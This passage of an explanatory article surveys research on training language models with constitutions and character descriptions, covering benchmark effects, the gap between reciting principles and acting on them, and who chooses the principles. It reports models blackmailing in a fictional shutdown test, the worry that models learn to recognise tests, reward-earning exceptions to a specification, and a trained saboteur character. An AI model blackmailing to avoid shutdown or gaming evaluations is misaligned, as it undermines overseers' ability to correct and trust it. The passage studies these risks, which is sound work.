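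These tests measure whether a model keeps a recognisable manner, which it can do without having good judgement. When asked where to buy steroids, the differently trained models all declined to help, each in its own voice. The models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using other models as judges may have introduced bias.

They report that the training barely affected general abilities except when the character was malicious. But on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Qwen model fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the one promoting flourishing. The other two models changed less, and one improved slightly. The flourishing character's description includes telling hard truths, so a constitution that asks for candour does not guarantee accurate answers.

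### Reciting principles and acting on them

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models trained on documents about Claude's constitution also behave in line with what they learned. The models that recalled more of the constitution gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But the models described "Claude's" beliefs and "your" beliefs differently, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character it has learned about.

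Google DeepMind's team found that its early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. A developer who tests a model by asking about its principles could therefore conclude too soon that the training has worked.

Tests of conduct also have a weakness, which is that the most dramatic ones are fictional. A capable model may notice that a company's emails are unlikely to reveal both the model's planned shutdown and an engineer's affair. OpenAI's researchers warn that training on documents about AI conduct might improve scores by making models better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero applies to their current tests and does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Blackmail is also very different from the everyday failings of assistants. Google DeepMind's test with the deluded client is closer to them, but none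 of these experiments measured whether learning reasons makes a model give bad news more tactfully or notice that the car has to be at the car wash.

### Who chooses the reasons?

The cheese experiment worked as well for political opinions as for thrift, and Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure to train a saboteur and a loving assistant. The method therefore does not protect against badly chosen principles. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose the principles for their own models. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and publication lets outsiders such as Mowshowitz object to particular passages.

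A model may also learn something different from what its developer wrote. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that training will most easily instil values that come up often in early training data and are already common in pretraining text. It also discusses the possibility that a model learns most of its specification but keeps some unprincipled exceptions because they earn reward. Someone who read only the specification couldn't know about these exceptions, just as someone who read only the cheese conversations couldn't have guessed that one of the two models would end up with opinions on economic policy.
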